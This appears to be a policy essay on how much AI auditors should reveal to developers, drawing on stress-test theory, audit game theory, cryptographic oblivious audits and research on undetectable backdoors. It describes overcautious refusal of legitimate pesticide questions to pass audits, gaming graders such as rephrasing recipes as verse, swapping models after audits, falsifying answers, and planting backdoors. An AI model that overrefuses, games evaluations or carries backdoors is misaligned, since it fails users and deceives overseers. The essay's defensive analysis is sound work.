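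Leitner and Williams ask whether a regulator should reveal its stress-test model in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). In their theory, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would do in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate. The bank wants to take more risk than is good for society. If it buys the risky asset and the regulator's estimate is below the pass mark, it has to sell the asset and bear the cost of failing.

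Suppose a bank would gain $100 million from a set of loans, and failing the test would cost it $300 million. It will make the loans only if it has at least a 75 per cent chance of passing, because at that point the expected gain and the expected loss are both $75 million. Now suppose that sound loans have a 60 per cent chance of passing and reckless ones have a 20 per cent chance:

- If the regulator reveals its estimate beforehand, the bank makes any loans that it knows will pass, including a fifth of the reckless ones. This is gaming, because the bank knows that those loans are bad.
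- If the regulator keeps its estimate secret, the bank makes no reckless loans, but it makes no sound ones either.
- If the regulator keeps its estimate secret and lowers the pass mark, sound loans might have an 80 per cent chance of passing and reckless ones 45 per cent. The bank then makes the sound loans and still avoids the reckless ones.

The third option explains the paper's first main result. If the regulator can set the pass mark freely, keeping the estimate secret is always better than revealing it in full.

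This changes if one pass mark must suit very different banks. A second bank that would lose only $50 million by failing needs just a one-in-three chance of passing to find the reckless loans worthwhile, so it would make them at the lower mark. A mark high enough to stop it could deter the first bank from making sound loans. Leitner and Williams show that if banks differ enough, full transparency is better than secrecy.

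Revealing part of the estimate can also help. A regulator could tell a bank when an asset scores very well and otherwise say nothing. A bank that heard nothing would become more careful, although one that was told of a high score could game the test. In the published version, Leitner and Williams (2023) find that some disclosure may be best if banks have a high appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly.

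The bank knows the pass mark in all of these cases. The regulator keeps secret only how it measures the bank, so the theory doesn't support hiding the pass mark too.

An AI developer that does not know how an auditor identifies hazardous requests could also become too cautious. It might train its chatbot to refuse every question about pesticides, because a few of them could count as questions about nerve agents. The chatbot would do well in the audit but could not answer a farmer's legitimate question about pesticides. Lowering the pass mark from 297 refusals to 290 would reduce the pressure to refuse everything.

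### The Federal Reserve decides to publish

For years the Fed gave only a broad description of its models. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, defended this in 2016, saying, "Full disclosure would permit firms to game the system." In 2019 the Fed began to release more detail about some equations and show how its models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still did not reveal the models in full.

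Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024, demanding more transparency and a say in the rules. In October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to seek comment on a rule that would publish its stress test models for the first time, as GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports. The documentation covers the models' equations, variables and assumptions, and the reasons for them, according to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

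The board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will seek public input on its models and recession scenarios every year and average results over two years. Averaging will begin in 2028 so that it uses only models the public has had a chance to comment on, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese financial press article by 鲍 (Bao). The Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without much effect on their overall level. Michael Barr, the governor who voted no, warned that the rules would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient.

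It is too early to know whether Barr is right. The Fed planned to run the 2026 test mostly on the previous year's models, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), and it had already published documentation for them. All the large banks passed. But the Federal Reserve (2026) had decided in February to leave their capital requirements unchanged until 2027, so the banks had less reason than usual to game the test. The first test that uses published models and affects capital requirements will provide better evidence.

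The new rules contain at least one partial defence against gaming. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sets of market shocks each year. The Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss, so a bank that protected itself against only one would gain little.

The 2026 test covered 32 large banks with varied businesses. If the banks differ enough, Leitner and Williams's theory supports the Fed's decision, although it gives no threshold for how much difference is enough. The Fed also chose to publish its models instead of showing them only to the banks, so an independent economist can object if an equation is too lenient.

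### Announcing how many inspections there will be

An auditor can tell a developer how intensively it will inspect without disclosing what it will check. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for audits of data deletion. Under European and Chinese law, people can ask a company to delete their personal data, but a model already trained on the data is still influenced by it. Retraining a large model from scratch is too expensive, so a company can use machine unlearning, which adjusts the trained model to remove most of that influence. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, so the company is tempted to do as little as possible.

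The theory has two players. The operator, meaning the company that runs the model, chooses a number ε (epsilon), which limits how different the adjusted model can be from one that never saw the data. At zero, removal is complete, and higher values mean weaker removal. The auditor chooses the number of inspections, m. Because unlearning leaves only statistical traces, each inspection can miss a violation. In the simplest version of the theory:

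chance of detecting a violation = 1 − e^(−m × ε)

Ten inspections would detect a violation 63 per cent of the time if ε were 0.1, but only 39 per cent if ε were 0.05. An operator that fails any inspection pays a fine and has to redo the deletion to a required level. The auditor wants thorough deletion, but it also wants its income from fines to exceed the cost of inspections.

Lin and colleagues first assume that the auditor keeps the number of inspections secret, so the players choose simultaneously, neither seeing the other's choice. Since the operator cannot see the number, adding an inspection does not make the operator delete more. The auditor therefore considers only money, and adds inspections until the next one would cost more than it brings in through fines. The operator can work this out and chooses ε accordingly.

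If the auditor discloses the number, m, the game becomes sequential. The auditor announces m and the operator responds, so the auditor can choose m for its effect on the operator's behaviour. Disclosure can't make the auditor worse off by its own measure, because it could always announce the number it would have chosen in secret and get the same response. Lin and colleagues prove that the auditor can always do better by disclosing than by keeping the number secret.

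But doing better by the auditor's measure doesn't necessarily mean that more data gets deleted. Suppose people have asked the operator to delete 2 per cent of its training data, and the fine is 20 times the cost of an inspection. With the paper's other settings, the simplest version of the formulas gives roughly these results:

| | Secret number | Announced number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections | 6.2 | 2.7 |
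| ε (higher means weaker deletion) | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Chance of detecting a violation | 40% | 27% |
| Fines minus inspection costs (in units of one inspection) | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Lin and colleagues prove that an auditor that cares enough about fines relative to compliance makes more money by announcing fewer inspections than it would have carried out in secret, and that the operator then deletes the data less thoroughly. An auditor that cared overwhelmingly about compliance could instead promise more inspections, and the operator would delete more thoroughly. An auditor of AI safety should therefore not keep the fines it imposes.

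The abstract says that disclosed auditing raises the auditor's payoff by up to 2549.30 per cent and the operator's by up to 74.60 per cent. Those figures use traditional risk-based auditing as the baseline, in which the auditor considers the estimated risk and its own costs but ignores how the operator will react. Much of the gain comes from taking the operator's reaction into account, which an auditor can do without disclosing anything:

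| Comparison | Auditor's largest gain | Operator's largest gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic but undisclosed auditing, against traditional auditing | 1404.84% | 72.09% |
| Strategic and disclosed auditing, against traditional auditing | 2549.30% | 74.60% |
| Disclosed strategic auditing, against undisclosed strategic auditing | 562.69% | 41.25% |

The direction of these results matters more than their size. The figures are maximums, and the gains over traditional auditing were largest when people had asked for the deletion of 2 per cent of the data or less. The auditor's payoff is a score that can be close to zero, so a small improvement can be a very large percentage increase. The simulations used a model with only 7,850 parameters that recognises handwritten digits.

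Disclosure works only if the operator believes the auditor will do what it announced. Once the operator has chosen how thoroughly to delete the data, the auditor could save money by skipping some of the promised inspections. Other people could notice this by counting the inspections, but only if the auditor had made its promise publicly.

Lin and colleagues disclose the number of inspections but not the test items. An auditor could follow their advice by announcing that it will send a chatbot 3,000 prompts instead of 300, without showing anyone the prompts. Their theory doesn't support giving the developer the prompts.

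### Blind spots

In Lin and colleagues' theory, the operator decides only how thoroughly to delete data. An AI developer, however, has to divide its safety work among many hazards. If it knows which ones the auditor will examine most closely, it can move its effort to those and neglect the others.

*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses this problem for audits that use personal data. Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a hiring tool wrongly rejects people from each ethnic group. To protect the individuals in the data, an audit service adds random noise to each group's error rate before releasing it. Under this technique, called differential privacy, the auditor must divide a fixed privacy budget among the groups. Giving one group more of the budget makes its figure more accurate but leaves less for the others. The auditor must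 also decide which figures to investigate.

The auditor announces both decisions, and the developer then chooses how much work to do on each problem. The developer wants to limit its costs and the harm that the audit is likely to detect, but doesn't care about harm in general, so it works hardest where the figures are most accurate and a follow-up is most likely.

In one worked example, three problems each cause one unit of harm before the developer does anything. The auditor considers the first problem three times as important as each of the others.

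| | Equal attention to all three | Extra attention to the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of follow-up | 33%, 33%, 33% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Share of privacy budget | 33%, 33%, 33% | 80%, 10%, 10% |
| Developer's effort | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.38, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Harm that remains | 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.95, 0.95 |

With extra attention on the first problem, the developer puts almost eight times as much effort into it as into either of the others. The auditor is satisfied because total harm, weighted by importance, falls from 4.19 to 3.97. But total unweighted harm rises from 2.51 to 2.59, and people affected by the second and third problems are worse off. Whether the audit did any good depends on whether the auditor was right about which problem mattered most.

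Burnat and Davidson also prove, for a simple case, that uneven attention can make things worse even by the auditor's own measure. In that case, two problems are equally harmful, the developer uses its whole budget, and the auditor gives at least as much weight to what it might miss on the less visible problem as on the more visible one. A developer that shifts effort towards the more visible problem then does worse than one that divides its effort equally, because each additional hour on the same problem achieves less. In other cases, the effect depends on the details.

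An auditor can reduce the damage by anticipating the developer's response. Compared with giving every problem equal attention, the proposed method for dividing attention lowered a weighted measure of poorly observed harm in most of the simulations, by 5 to 14 per cent when the problems were equally important and by 20 to 44 per cent when they were not. But these simulations assume that developers respond as the theory predicts. Nobody has tested this in a real audit of this kind, and audits of AI harms that use differential privacy are still mostly an idea.

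### Which parts of the standard to reveal

These theories reach different conclusions about openness and secrecy because they consider disclosing different things. In Lin and colleagues' model, the auditor announces how much it will test, while in Burnat and Davidson's it announces where. A developer that knows only the number of tests can respond only by taking more or less care overall. If it knows where the tests will be, it can limit its care to those places.

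| Part of the audit | Should the developer know it beforehand? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a failure | Yes | It can avoid failures without making the model refuse harmless requests |
| The pass mark | Yes | It can judge how much work it needs to do |
| The number of tests and the penalty | Yes | The auditor's promise can influence its behaviour |
| Which topics will get the most attention | Only if the penalty is too weak to make it work on every topic | It will probably neglect the rest |
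| The test items | No | It could fix only those items |

The second-to-last row is the hardest to apply, because an auditor would need to know how much the developer fears failing. A cautious auditor could publish the full list of topics, say that any of them could come up, and choose among them at random. If developers then did almost nothing, the auditor could publish a shorter list the following year.

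The auditor has more reason to hide details of how it grades answers than to hide what counts as a failure, but less reason than to hide the test items. A developer needs to know that a warning followed by half a recipe is a failure, but not that the grading software tends to overlook recipes written as poems, which is a weakness the developer could exploit.

The theories also assume that organisations act mainly out of self-interest. A developer that wants a safe model but has overlooked a hazard would benefit from a detailed standard, as the developer in the Swahili example did. The more an auditor trusts a developer's intentions, the more it can safely reveal about where it will look.

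None of these theories gives an auditor a reason to tell the developer something but hide it from the public.

### The fairness of telling developers the rules

Even if secrecy worked, it might be unfair. A developer can't deliberately follow a rule it has never seen, or show that the rule is mistaken. If the auditor made a mistake like the one about cleaning with bleach, the developer might fail without ever learning why.

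American banking groups made a legal version of this argument against the Fed. They claimed that its opaque stress tests violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has also defended openness, saying that public feedback would let the Fed "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models" and make them fairer, in a statement quoted in regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

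That law doesn't bind a private auditor, and a developer that volunteers for an audit has less reason to complain than a bank that must take a test. The moral argument becomes stronger as the consequences become more serious. If a government required a company to pass an audit before releasing a model, a secret pass mark could cost the company billions of dollars for reasons it had no chance to understand or dispute.

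Fairness requires the auditor to reveal the rules, but not the questions. Someone taking a driving test should know that they must stop at red lights, but the examiner doesn't have to tell them which junctions they will drive through. A person who fails should be able to find out what they did wrong and appeal. An AI auditor could allow this by showing the developer the prompts it failed, then replacing them before the next audit.

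A restricted standard could be unfair to some developers. A start-up might have to hire the auditor before it could find out what a safe model needs to do, while a larger competitor had already been preparing for a year. If the auditor showed each company only its own version of the standard, neither could tell whether the other had an easier one.

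## Which guarantees survive when the developer knows the standard?

An auditor can tell a developer the rules and still learn something reliable from the test if it hides the right things or makes the developer commit to them in advance. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved several results about what those things are. These results hold however clever the developer is, but only if their assumptions are true, and in an audit those assumptions can fail in ordinary ways.

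### Fresh prompts for a model that cannot change

Suppose a developer knows everything about the 300-prompt test except the prompts. Before the auditor draws them, the developer commits to a model by giving the auditor its hash, a short string computed from the model's file. Any change to the file would change the hash, so the auditor can check later that nobody has swapped the model. The auditor then draws 300 prompts at random from a large pool, and the model refuses every one.

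If the model fails on a share p of the pool, then:

chance of no failures in 300 prompts = (1 − p)^300

This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.01. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the model fails on no more than about 1 per cent of the pool.

It doesn't matter that the developer has read the standard, because training the model to refuse everything in the pool lowers p, which is what the auditor wants to know. But if the developer had known the 300 prompts, it could have made the model refuse those and answer every other request. The auditor would have seen the same perfect score and learned nothing about any other prompt. The same is true if the developer can change the model after seeing the prompts.

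| What the auditor saw | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 300 prompts, no failures | 1.0% |
| 300 prompts, 3 failures (a bare pass) | 2.6% |
| 3,000 prompts, no failures | 0.1% |
| 30 prompts on one topic, no failures | 9.5% |

The last row matters if the 300 prompts are split equally among ten topics. The auditor can then say that the model rarely fails overall, but can't rule out that it answers one in eleven questions about nerve agents.

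The limit also applies only to the pool. If every prompt in it is in English, the auditor has learned nothing about how the model behaves in Swahili. Real attackers also don't draw their requests at random. An attacker who tried 100 different wordings, each with a 1 per cent chance of working, would succeed at least once about 63 per cent of the time.

Sampling is weakest for failures that are rare but very serious. If a model gives dangerous help on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 300 prompts will miss this 97 per cent of the time. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million prompts without a failure. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep using loosely structured red-teaming, in which experts search for failures however they like. This can prove that a failure exists, but finding none doesn't establish a failure rate, so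 neither method can replace the other.

### Scoring equivalent content by its worst version

The sampling limit assumes that the auditor marks each answer correctly. A developer that knows how the marking works may be able to make harmful content look harmless to the auditor's software. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem for social media platforms, which British and European regulators increasingly judge by safety metrics.

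Suppose a regulator scores each post that a platform recommends to children, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, and the platform passes if the average is at most 0.20. In Burnat and Davidson's main example, one harmful post scores 0.85, but an equally harmful version, perhaps with only the caption or wording changed, scores 0.10. If the platform recommends only the altered version, its average is 0.10 and it passes, although everything it recommends to children is harmful. Burnat and Davidson prove that a platform can improve its score in this way whenever two versions of the same harmful content score differently.

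In their repair, the auditor groups equivalent versions into classes and gives every version the highest score in its class. The altered post now scores 0.85 too, so the platform gains nothing by altering it. They prove that no smaller increase in scores is enough if the auditor wants to treat equivalent versions alike and never lower a score.

The repaired score gives the auditor a ceiling on the harm:

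share of recommendations that are harmful ≤ average score ÷ coverage + labelling error

The auditor finds the coverage by taking the highest score in each harmful class and then picking the lowest of these. The example has three harmful classes, with top scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, so the coverage is 0.85. Every harmful recommendation adds at least 0.85 to the total. If the average is 0.20 and the labels are right, at most 0.20 ÷ 0.85, or about 23.5%, of the recommendations can be harmful.

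Without the repair, a harmful recommendation might add only 0.10. The ceiling would then be 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2.0, or 200 per cent of all recommendations, so it would impose no limit.

| How the auditor scores each version | Ceiling on harmful share | Harmful share after the platform games the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By its own score | 200% (meaningless) | 100% |
| By the average of its class | 42.1% | 14.6% |
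| By the maximum of its class | 23.5% | 7.4% |

The last figure is well below its ceiling because harmless posts also have small scores, which use up most of the platform's allowance. In 500 randomly generated examples, the harmful share averaged 100 per cent when the auditor scored each version separately and 11.6 per cent when it used the maximum. Burnat and Davidson invented the scores and the platform's preferences, so there is no reason to expect gaps of this size on a real platform. The ceiling doesn't depend on the platform's preferences.

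The guarantee depends on how the auditor groups sentences into classes. One of the paper's classes contains four sentences that express hatred of women with different verbs, such as "despise" and "detest". Auditors usually group sentences by asking people whether they mean the same thing, and people will sometimes disagree. If the auditor labels even one harmful version as harmless, the platform can recommend that version and nothing else. A low average error rate is therefore not enough, and the auditor needs to check every version or limit the possible error for each one.

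The ceiling also becomes useless if every version of some harmful post gets a low score. If the top score in one class were 0.05, for example, the ceiling would be 400 per cent. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such a class separately, as uncertified, until the auditor has better software for it.

The same repair could help with chatbots. Suppose an auditor's software gives a plain recipe for a nerve agent a score of 0.85 and the same recipe in verse 0.10. A developer could pass by training its chatbot to answer in verse. The auditor could prevent this by giving both versions a score of 0.85. But a platform chooses among a limited number of posts, whereas a chatbot can write the same recipe in endless ways, and the auditor won't have thought of them all.

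Burnat and Davidson explicitly leave out new versions that fall outside the published rules, false labels, attacks on the scoring software, sampling error, manipulation by users, and what happens across several platforms. They also omit bargaining over the rules, which is a particular worry under a restricted standard. A developer could persuade the auditor that poems are a separate kind of content and need their own class. The poem's score would then return to 0.10 and the ceiling to 200 per cent, and no outsider would see that the classes had changed.

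### Catching a developer that swaps its model

A developer might answer the auditor's questions with one model and give its customers another. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) ask how much an auditor can learn if the developer may change its model after the audit. They assume that the new model must answer the auditor's questions exactly as the old one did, because the auditor could ask them again.

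Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lender's model approves men and women at the same rate. The gap between the two rates can be anything from −1 to +1, a range of 2. If the lender's model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, then after the audit:

range of possible gaps = 2 − (share of men asked about + share of women asked about)

If the regulator asks about a tenth of each group, the range is still 1.8, because the new model could approve all the remaining women and reject all the remaining men, or do the opposite. To narrow the range to 0.1, the regulator would have to ask about 95 per cent of everybody.

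The formula depends only on the number of questions, so it doesn't matter which people the regulator asks about. Godinot and colleagues conclude that no strategy can beat random sampling here, even one that chooses each question based on earlier answers. An auditor can do better against a simple model, because a simple rule that fits a tenth of the applicants can't treat the rest completely differently. In tests of four kinds of model on three datasets, the room for manipulation grew with the model's flexibility. It came close to the maximum of 2 on two datasets, but the effect was weaker on the third, which concerned reoffending.

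These were small models that gave yes-or-no answers. The models behind chatbots are far more flexible, so carefully chosen questions are unlikely to help much if the developer swaps the model after the audit. Random sampling still measures the model that the auditor tested, but the auditor can't assume that the next model resembles it, which is why the developer's commitment to a specific model matters so much. A hash of the model's file isn't quite enough, because the same model can behave differently with other instructions or safety filters, so the auditor has to check those too.

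A developer can also lie during the audit by changing individual answers. An auditor that already knows some of the right answers may notice. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor that checks whether the answers treat both groups equally and whether they are close enough to a set of known answers.

This provably fails if the company has seen the known answers. If any set of answers would pass both checks, the company can work it out and submit it. A restricted standard that came with an answer key would give a developer the same opportunity.

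If the known answers are private, the company has to guess. Its best plan is to change as few of its true answers as possible and hope the result is close enough to what the auditor expects. The auditor can catch more lies by tolerating less disagreement, but if it tolerates less than the task allows, it will also flag honest companies whose models make ordinary mistakes.

In experiments with US census data and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues increased the number of known answers from 100 to 5,000, the gap a company could hide fell to zero for the task of detecting smiles, but not in the other three cases. Good models usually give the same answers about smiles, so the auditor could set a tight tolerance. Judging whether a chatbot has been deceptive is probably much more like the harder tasks,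 because competent people often disagree about it.

An auditor with no known answers to check against can compare the company's answers with what its customers see. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found differences between the data that TikTok supplied through its official interface and what appeared in the app. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) simulates such a comparison. Its model predicts who earns more than $50,000, and it gave women a favourable prediction 24 per cent as often as men, against a pass mark of 80 per cent. If the simulated company changed about a third of the unfavourable answers for women, it could pass any audit that relied on its official interface alone.

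When the auditor also checked answers against the public version, it caught the company 70 per cent of the time, using 127 of its 750 queries for these checks. The public version didn't record gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names and was right 94.2 per cent of the time. Wrong guesses produce a few mismatches even when a company is honest, so the auditor flagged the company only if it found more mismatches than wrong guesses could explain. The auditor has to measure this error rate itself, because a company that supplied the rate could exaggerate it to make its lies look like wrong guesses.

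An auditor of a chatbot could open ordinary accounts and send the same prompts. It would first have to measure how often the chatbot gives different answers to the same prompt anyway, and the developer must not be able to recognise the accounts. The method doesn't work for models that only the developer's staff use. For those, the auditor might compare its results with records of how staff used the model, but the developer controls the records too.

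### Hiding the questions and publishing the rules

A company that can see an auditor's questions can fix what the auditor asks about and leave the rest. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) gives an example that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked the regulators' keywords and celebrity names, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators then found fewer scams, and Meta avoided the expense of checking all its advertisers.

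Godinot and colleagues propose an audit in which the company answers questions without finding out which ones count. They call it oblivious, and it uses a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval. It works like this:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate questions, such as 2,000 loan applications.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest of the table, which works like the hash of a model. The digest doesn't reveal the answers, but the company can't change them afterwards without the auditor noticing.
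3. The auditor secretly picks, say, 400 of the questions at random.
4. For each one, the auditor sends an encrypted list of zeros with a single one, which marks the place of the answer it wants.
5. The company multiplies its table by the encrypted list and returns the result, which is still encrypted.
6. The auditor decrypts the result, checks it against the digest, and works out whether the company has passed.

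Suppose the table holds four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the list 0, 0, 1, 0 in encrypted form. The company multiplies each answer by the matching entry and adds the results, which gives 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, the third answer. The company can do this arithmetic on the encrypted list without telling the ones from the zeros, so it never learns which answer it has sent. The auditor sees only the answers it asked for.

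The company can read the candidate questions and the pass mark, and both could be made public. Only the auditor's choice from those questions has to stay secret.

This matters because hiding unfairness is very easy when a company knows the questions. If an auditor asks about 200 men and 200 women, and the gap between the groups is one percentage point too large, the company has to change only two answers. To catch lies, Godinot and colleagues have the auditor include some check questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from the company's public service. They then calculate how many answers a company would change to hide half of its gap, and how often 50 check questions would catch it:

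| What the model predicts, and the groups compared | Answers changed: ordinary audit | Answers changed: oblivious audit | Chance of being caught: ordinary audit | Chance of being caught: oblivious audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Reoffending, by gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

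The company changes about four times as many answers, but this overstates the benefit. Part of the increase arises because the candidate set was twice as large as the audit. The rest comes from assuming that a company that can't see the questions will change extra answers in case the draw is unlucky. The figures for all seven comparisons in the paper fit a company that removes its whole gap instead of half of it.

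A bolder company could remove only half of the gap across the candidate set. It would then change the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the check questions would be no more likely to catch it, but it would pass only about half the time. Hiding the questions therefore makes a dishonest company choose between falsifying more answers and taking a serious risk of failing.

The gain is smaller when the pass mark is very strict. Suppose a chatbot answers 5 per cent of hazardous requests. If the developer sees the 300 prompts, it can expect 15 failures and has to change 12 of them to reach 297 refusals. If the auditor hides its 300 prompts among 3,000 candidates, the developer has to change about 136 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of passing. That is many more lies, but the share of answers that are lies rises only from 4 per cent to 4.5 per cent. The chance that a check question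 falls on a lie depends on that share, so adding check questions would help the auditor more than hiding the prompts.

The technique takes little computation. With a table of 128 kilobytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, retrieving an answer took roughly one millisecond and used 8 kilobytes of data. With a table of 8 gigabytes, it took 3.6 seconds. The company doesn't have to alter its model, but it does have to run the model on every candidate question. Chatbot answers, which Godinot and colleagues did not test, would each take more work to retrieve because they are much longer than a yes or a no.

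An oblivious audit can still fail if the candidate questions are unrepresentative, since a company could behave well on those and badly elsewhere. It is also weak when one group is small, as the figures for hate speech show. A stronger method would run the model on encrypted questions, so the company never saw any candidates. This is currently far too slow for large models and often requires changes to how they work.

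### Keeping the test usable

Most auditors will rely on simpler protections. For example, Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to train on test items. The FrontierMath case showed that outsiders can't easily check such a promise.

Auditors can partly check whether a developer has trained on the test by planting canary data among the test items. A canary might be a long random string of characters or a question about a chemical that the auditor has invented, neither of which anyone would come across by chance. If a later model can complete the string or describe the chemical, its developer has almost certainly trained on the test, whether deliberately or by accident, such as by copying the wrong folder. Finding no trace of a canary proves little, because a developer that wanted to cheat could delete anything that looked odd or have another model rewrite the prompts before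 training on them.

Writing new items for every audit is more reliable, but it is expensive in fields such as biosecurity, where few people can write good questions. An auditor there could keep a large reserve of items and draw a small random sample from it for each audit.

Auditors can also mislead themselves or their readers. An auditor that sees the results before setting its criteria might count a borderline answer as a refusal, or report only the measure on which the model did best. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors pre-register their tests, which is common practice in the sciences. Before it has any results, the auditor writes down the questions it wants to answer, the measures it will use and what counts as success. It should still be free to follow up surprises, as long as it says which tests it planned and which it added.

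An auditor can pre-register an audit without revealing the test prompts early if it publishes the plan together with a hash of the file that contains them. After the audit, an overseer with access to the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the auditor used the prompts it had chosen in advance.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Even if the prompts stay completely secret, an auditor can miss a well-hidden backdoor, meaning a secret way to make the model misbehave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer can add a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal.

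In their example, a bank pays an outside company to build a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications the company has never seen, and the model does well. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last few digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to people who would otherwise be refused.

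The construction uses digital signatures, which people also use to prove that a message came from them. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, but anybody can check one. The company adds a signature checker to an ordinary model. If the small details of an application form a valid signature, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as it did before.

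The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application that sets off the backdoor. If signatures are secure, it can't do this in any realistic amount of time, however many applications it tries. Even seeing some of the doctored applications wouldn't help it make a new one. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), hiding a backdoor from outside testing requires only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them.

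This is consistent with the sampling limit. A model with such a backdoor could refuse every hazardous request in the pool, so its failure rate there would be zero. The requests that trigger the backdoor are so rare that random sampling will never include one. An auditor can truthfully report that the model fails on less than 1 per cent of ordinary requests, even though somebody with the key could make it answer anything.

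An auditor who inspected the model's internal workings might well see a signature checker, but Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that stay hidden from an auditor with the complete model and all its training data. The developer runs the normal training program on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers that the program starts from. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, not the models behind today's chatbots, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

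Many backdoors come from poisoned training data, in which an attacker has labelled certain examples so that the model learns to react to a trigger. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such a backdoor can't have the protection of a digital signature. If a model can learn the trigger from the attacker's examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender couldn't learn.

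This should give an auditor only limited reassurance. The defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and having the model doesn't automatically provide them. Kaneko's proof also covers only attackers who insert a backdoor through the labels in the training data, such as an outsider who plants false examples on the web. A developer can write a backdoor directly into its model or choose the random numbers, so the proof doesn't apply to the company being audited.

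No public evidence shows that an AI developer has done anything like this, and most ways for a model to go wrong are much easier to find. An auditor that needs to rule it out has to examine how the model was built as well as how it behaves. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss methods by which a company could prove that it ran an agreed training program correctly, provided the auditor supplies the program's random numbers or helps generate them. These methods suit a company that only provides computing power for somebody else's program, but are much harder to apply when the company designs the training itself, as every leading AI developer does.

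## What can outsiders conclude when they cannot read the standard?

Accountants have a rule that an auditor should not offer a conclusion to people who will rely on the audit but can't read its criteria. The rule doesn't bind most AI evaluators, but it is a useful test of what a company can fairly claim after passing a restricted standard.

### Criteria that readers can get

The international assurance rules, ISAE 3000 (Revised), set conditions that must hold before an auditor accepts the work. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, one condition is that the criteria are suitable, which means that they are:

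- relevant, so that the result helps its users make decisions
- complete, leaving out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions
- reliable enough for different auditors to reach fairly consistent results
- neutral
- understandable

A standard for chatbots that covered only English might fail on completeness, since many users would want to know about other languages.

A separate condition is that the criteria "will be available to the intended users", so even an excellent standard fails if those users cannot see it. The auditor or the company can meet this condition by publishing the criteria, setting them out beside the company's own claims, or printing them in the audit report. Criteria that everybody already understands, such as measuring time in hours and minutes, also qualify.

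Sometimes only a small group needs the criteria, as when two companies want an auditor to check that they have kept to a contract. The auditor can then use criteria that nobody else has seen, but must warn readers that the criteria serve a specific purpose and that the result may not suit other purposes. The auditor may also limit the report to named readers, which makes it a restricted-use report.

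If the intended users won't have access to the criteria and the auditor can't change this, the auditor has to turn the work down as an assurance engagement. The only exception is work that the law requires, and even then the auditor can't mention ISAE 3000 in its report.

The American rules are similar, and in one respect stricter. Under *AT Section 101* of the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of public companies, an auditor should always restrict its report if only certain parties can get the criteria. Most other American work of this kind now follows newer rules, AT-C section 105 for concepts common to all such engagements and section 205 for examinations. According to *Expanding Options for Providing Attestation Services*, by Hepp, Reinstein and Weirich, section 205 directs auditors to confirm that the criteria are suitable and will be available to the intended users, and to put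 an alert in the report if only specified parties have them. The accountants' institute that writes these sections proposed revisions in early 2026, but they would not take effect until June 2029, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards* (2026).

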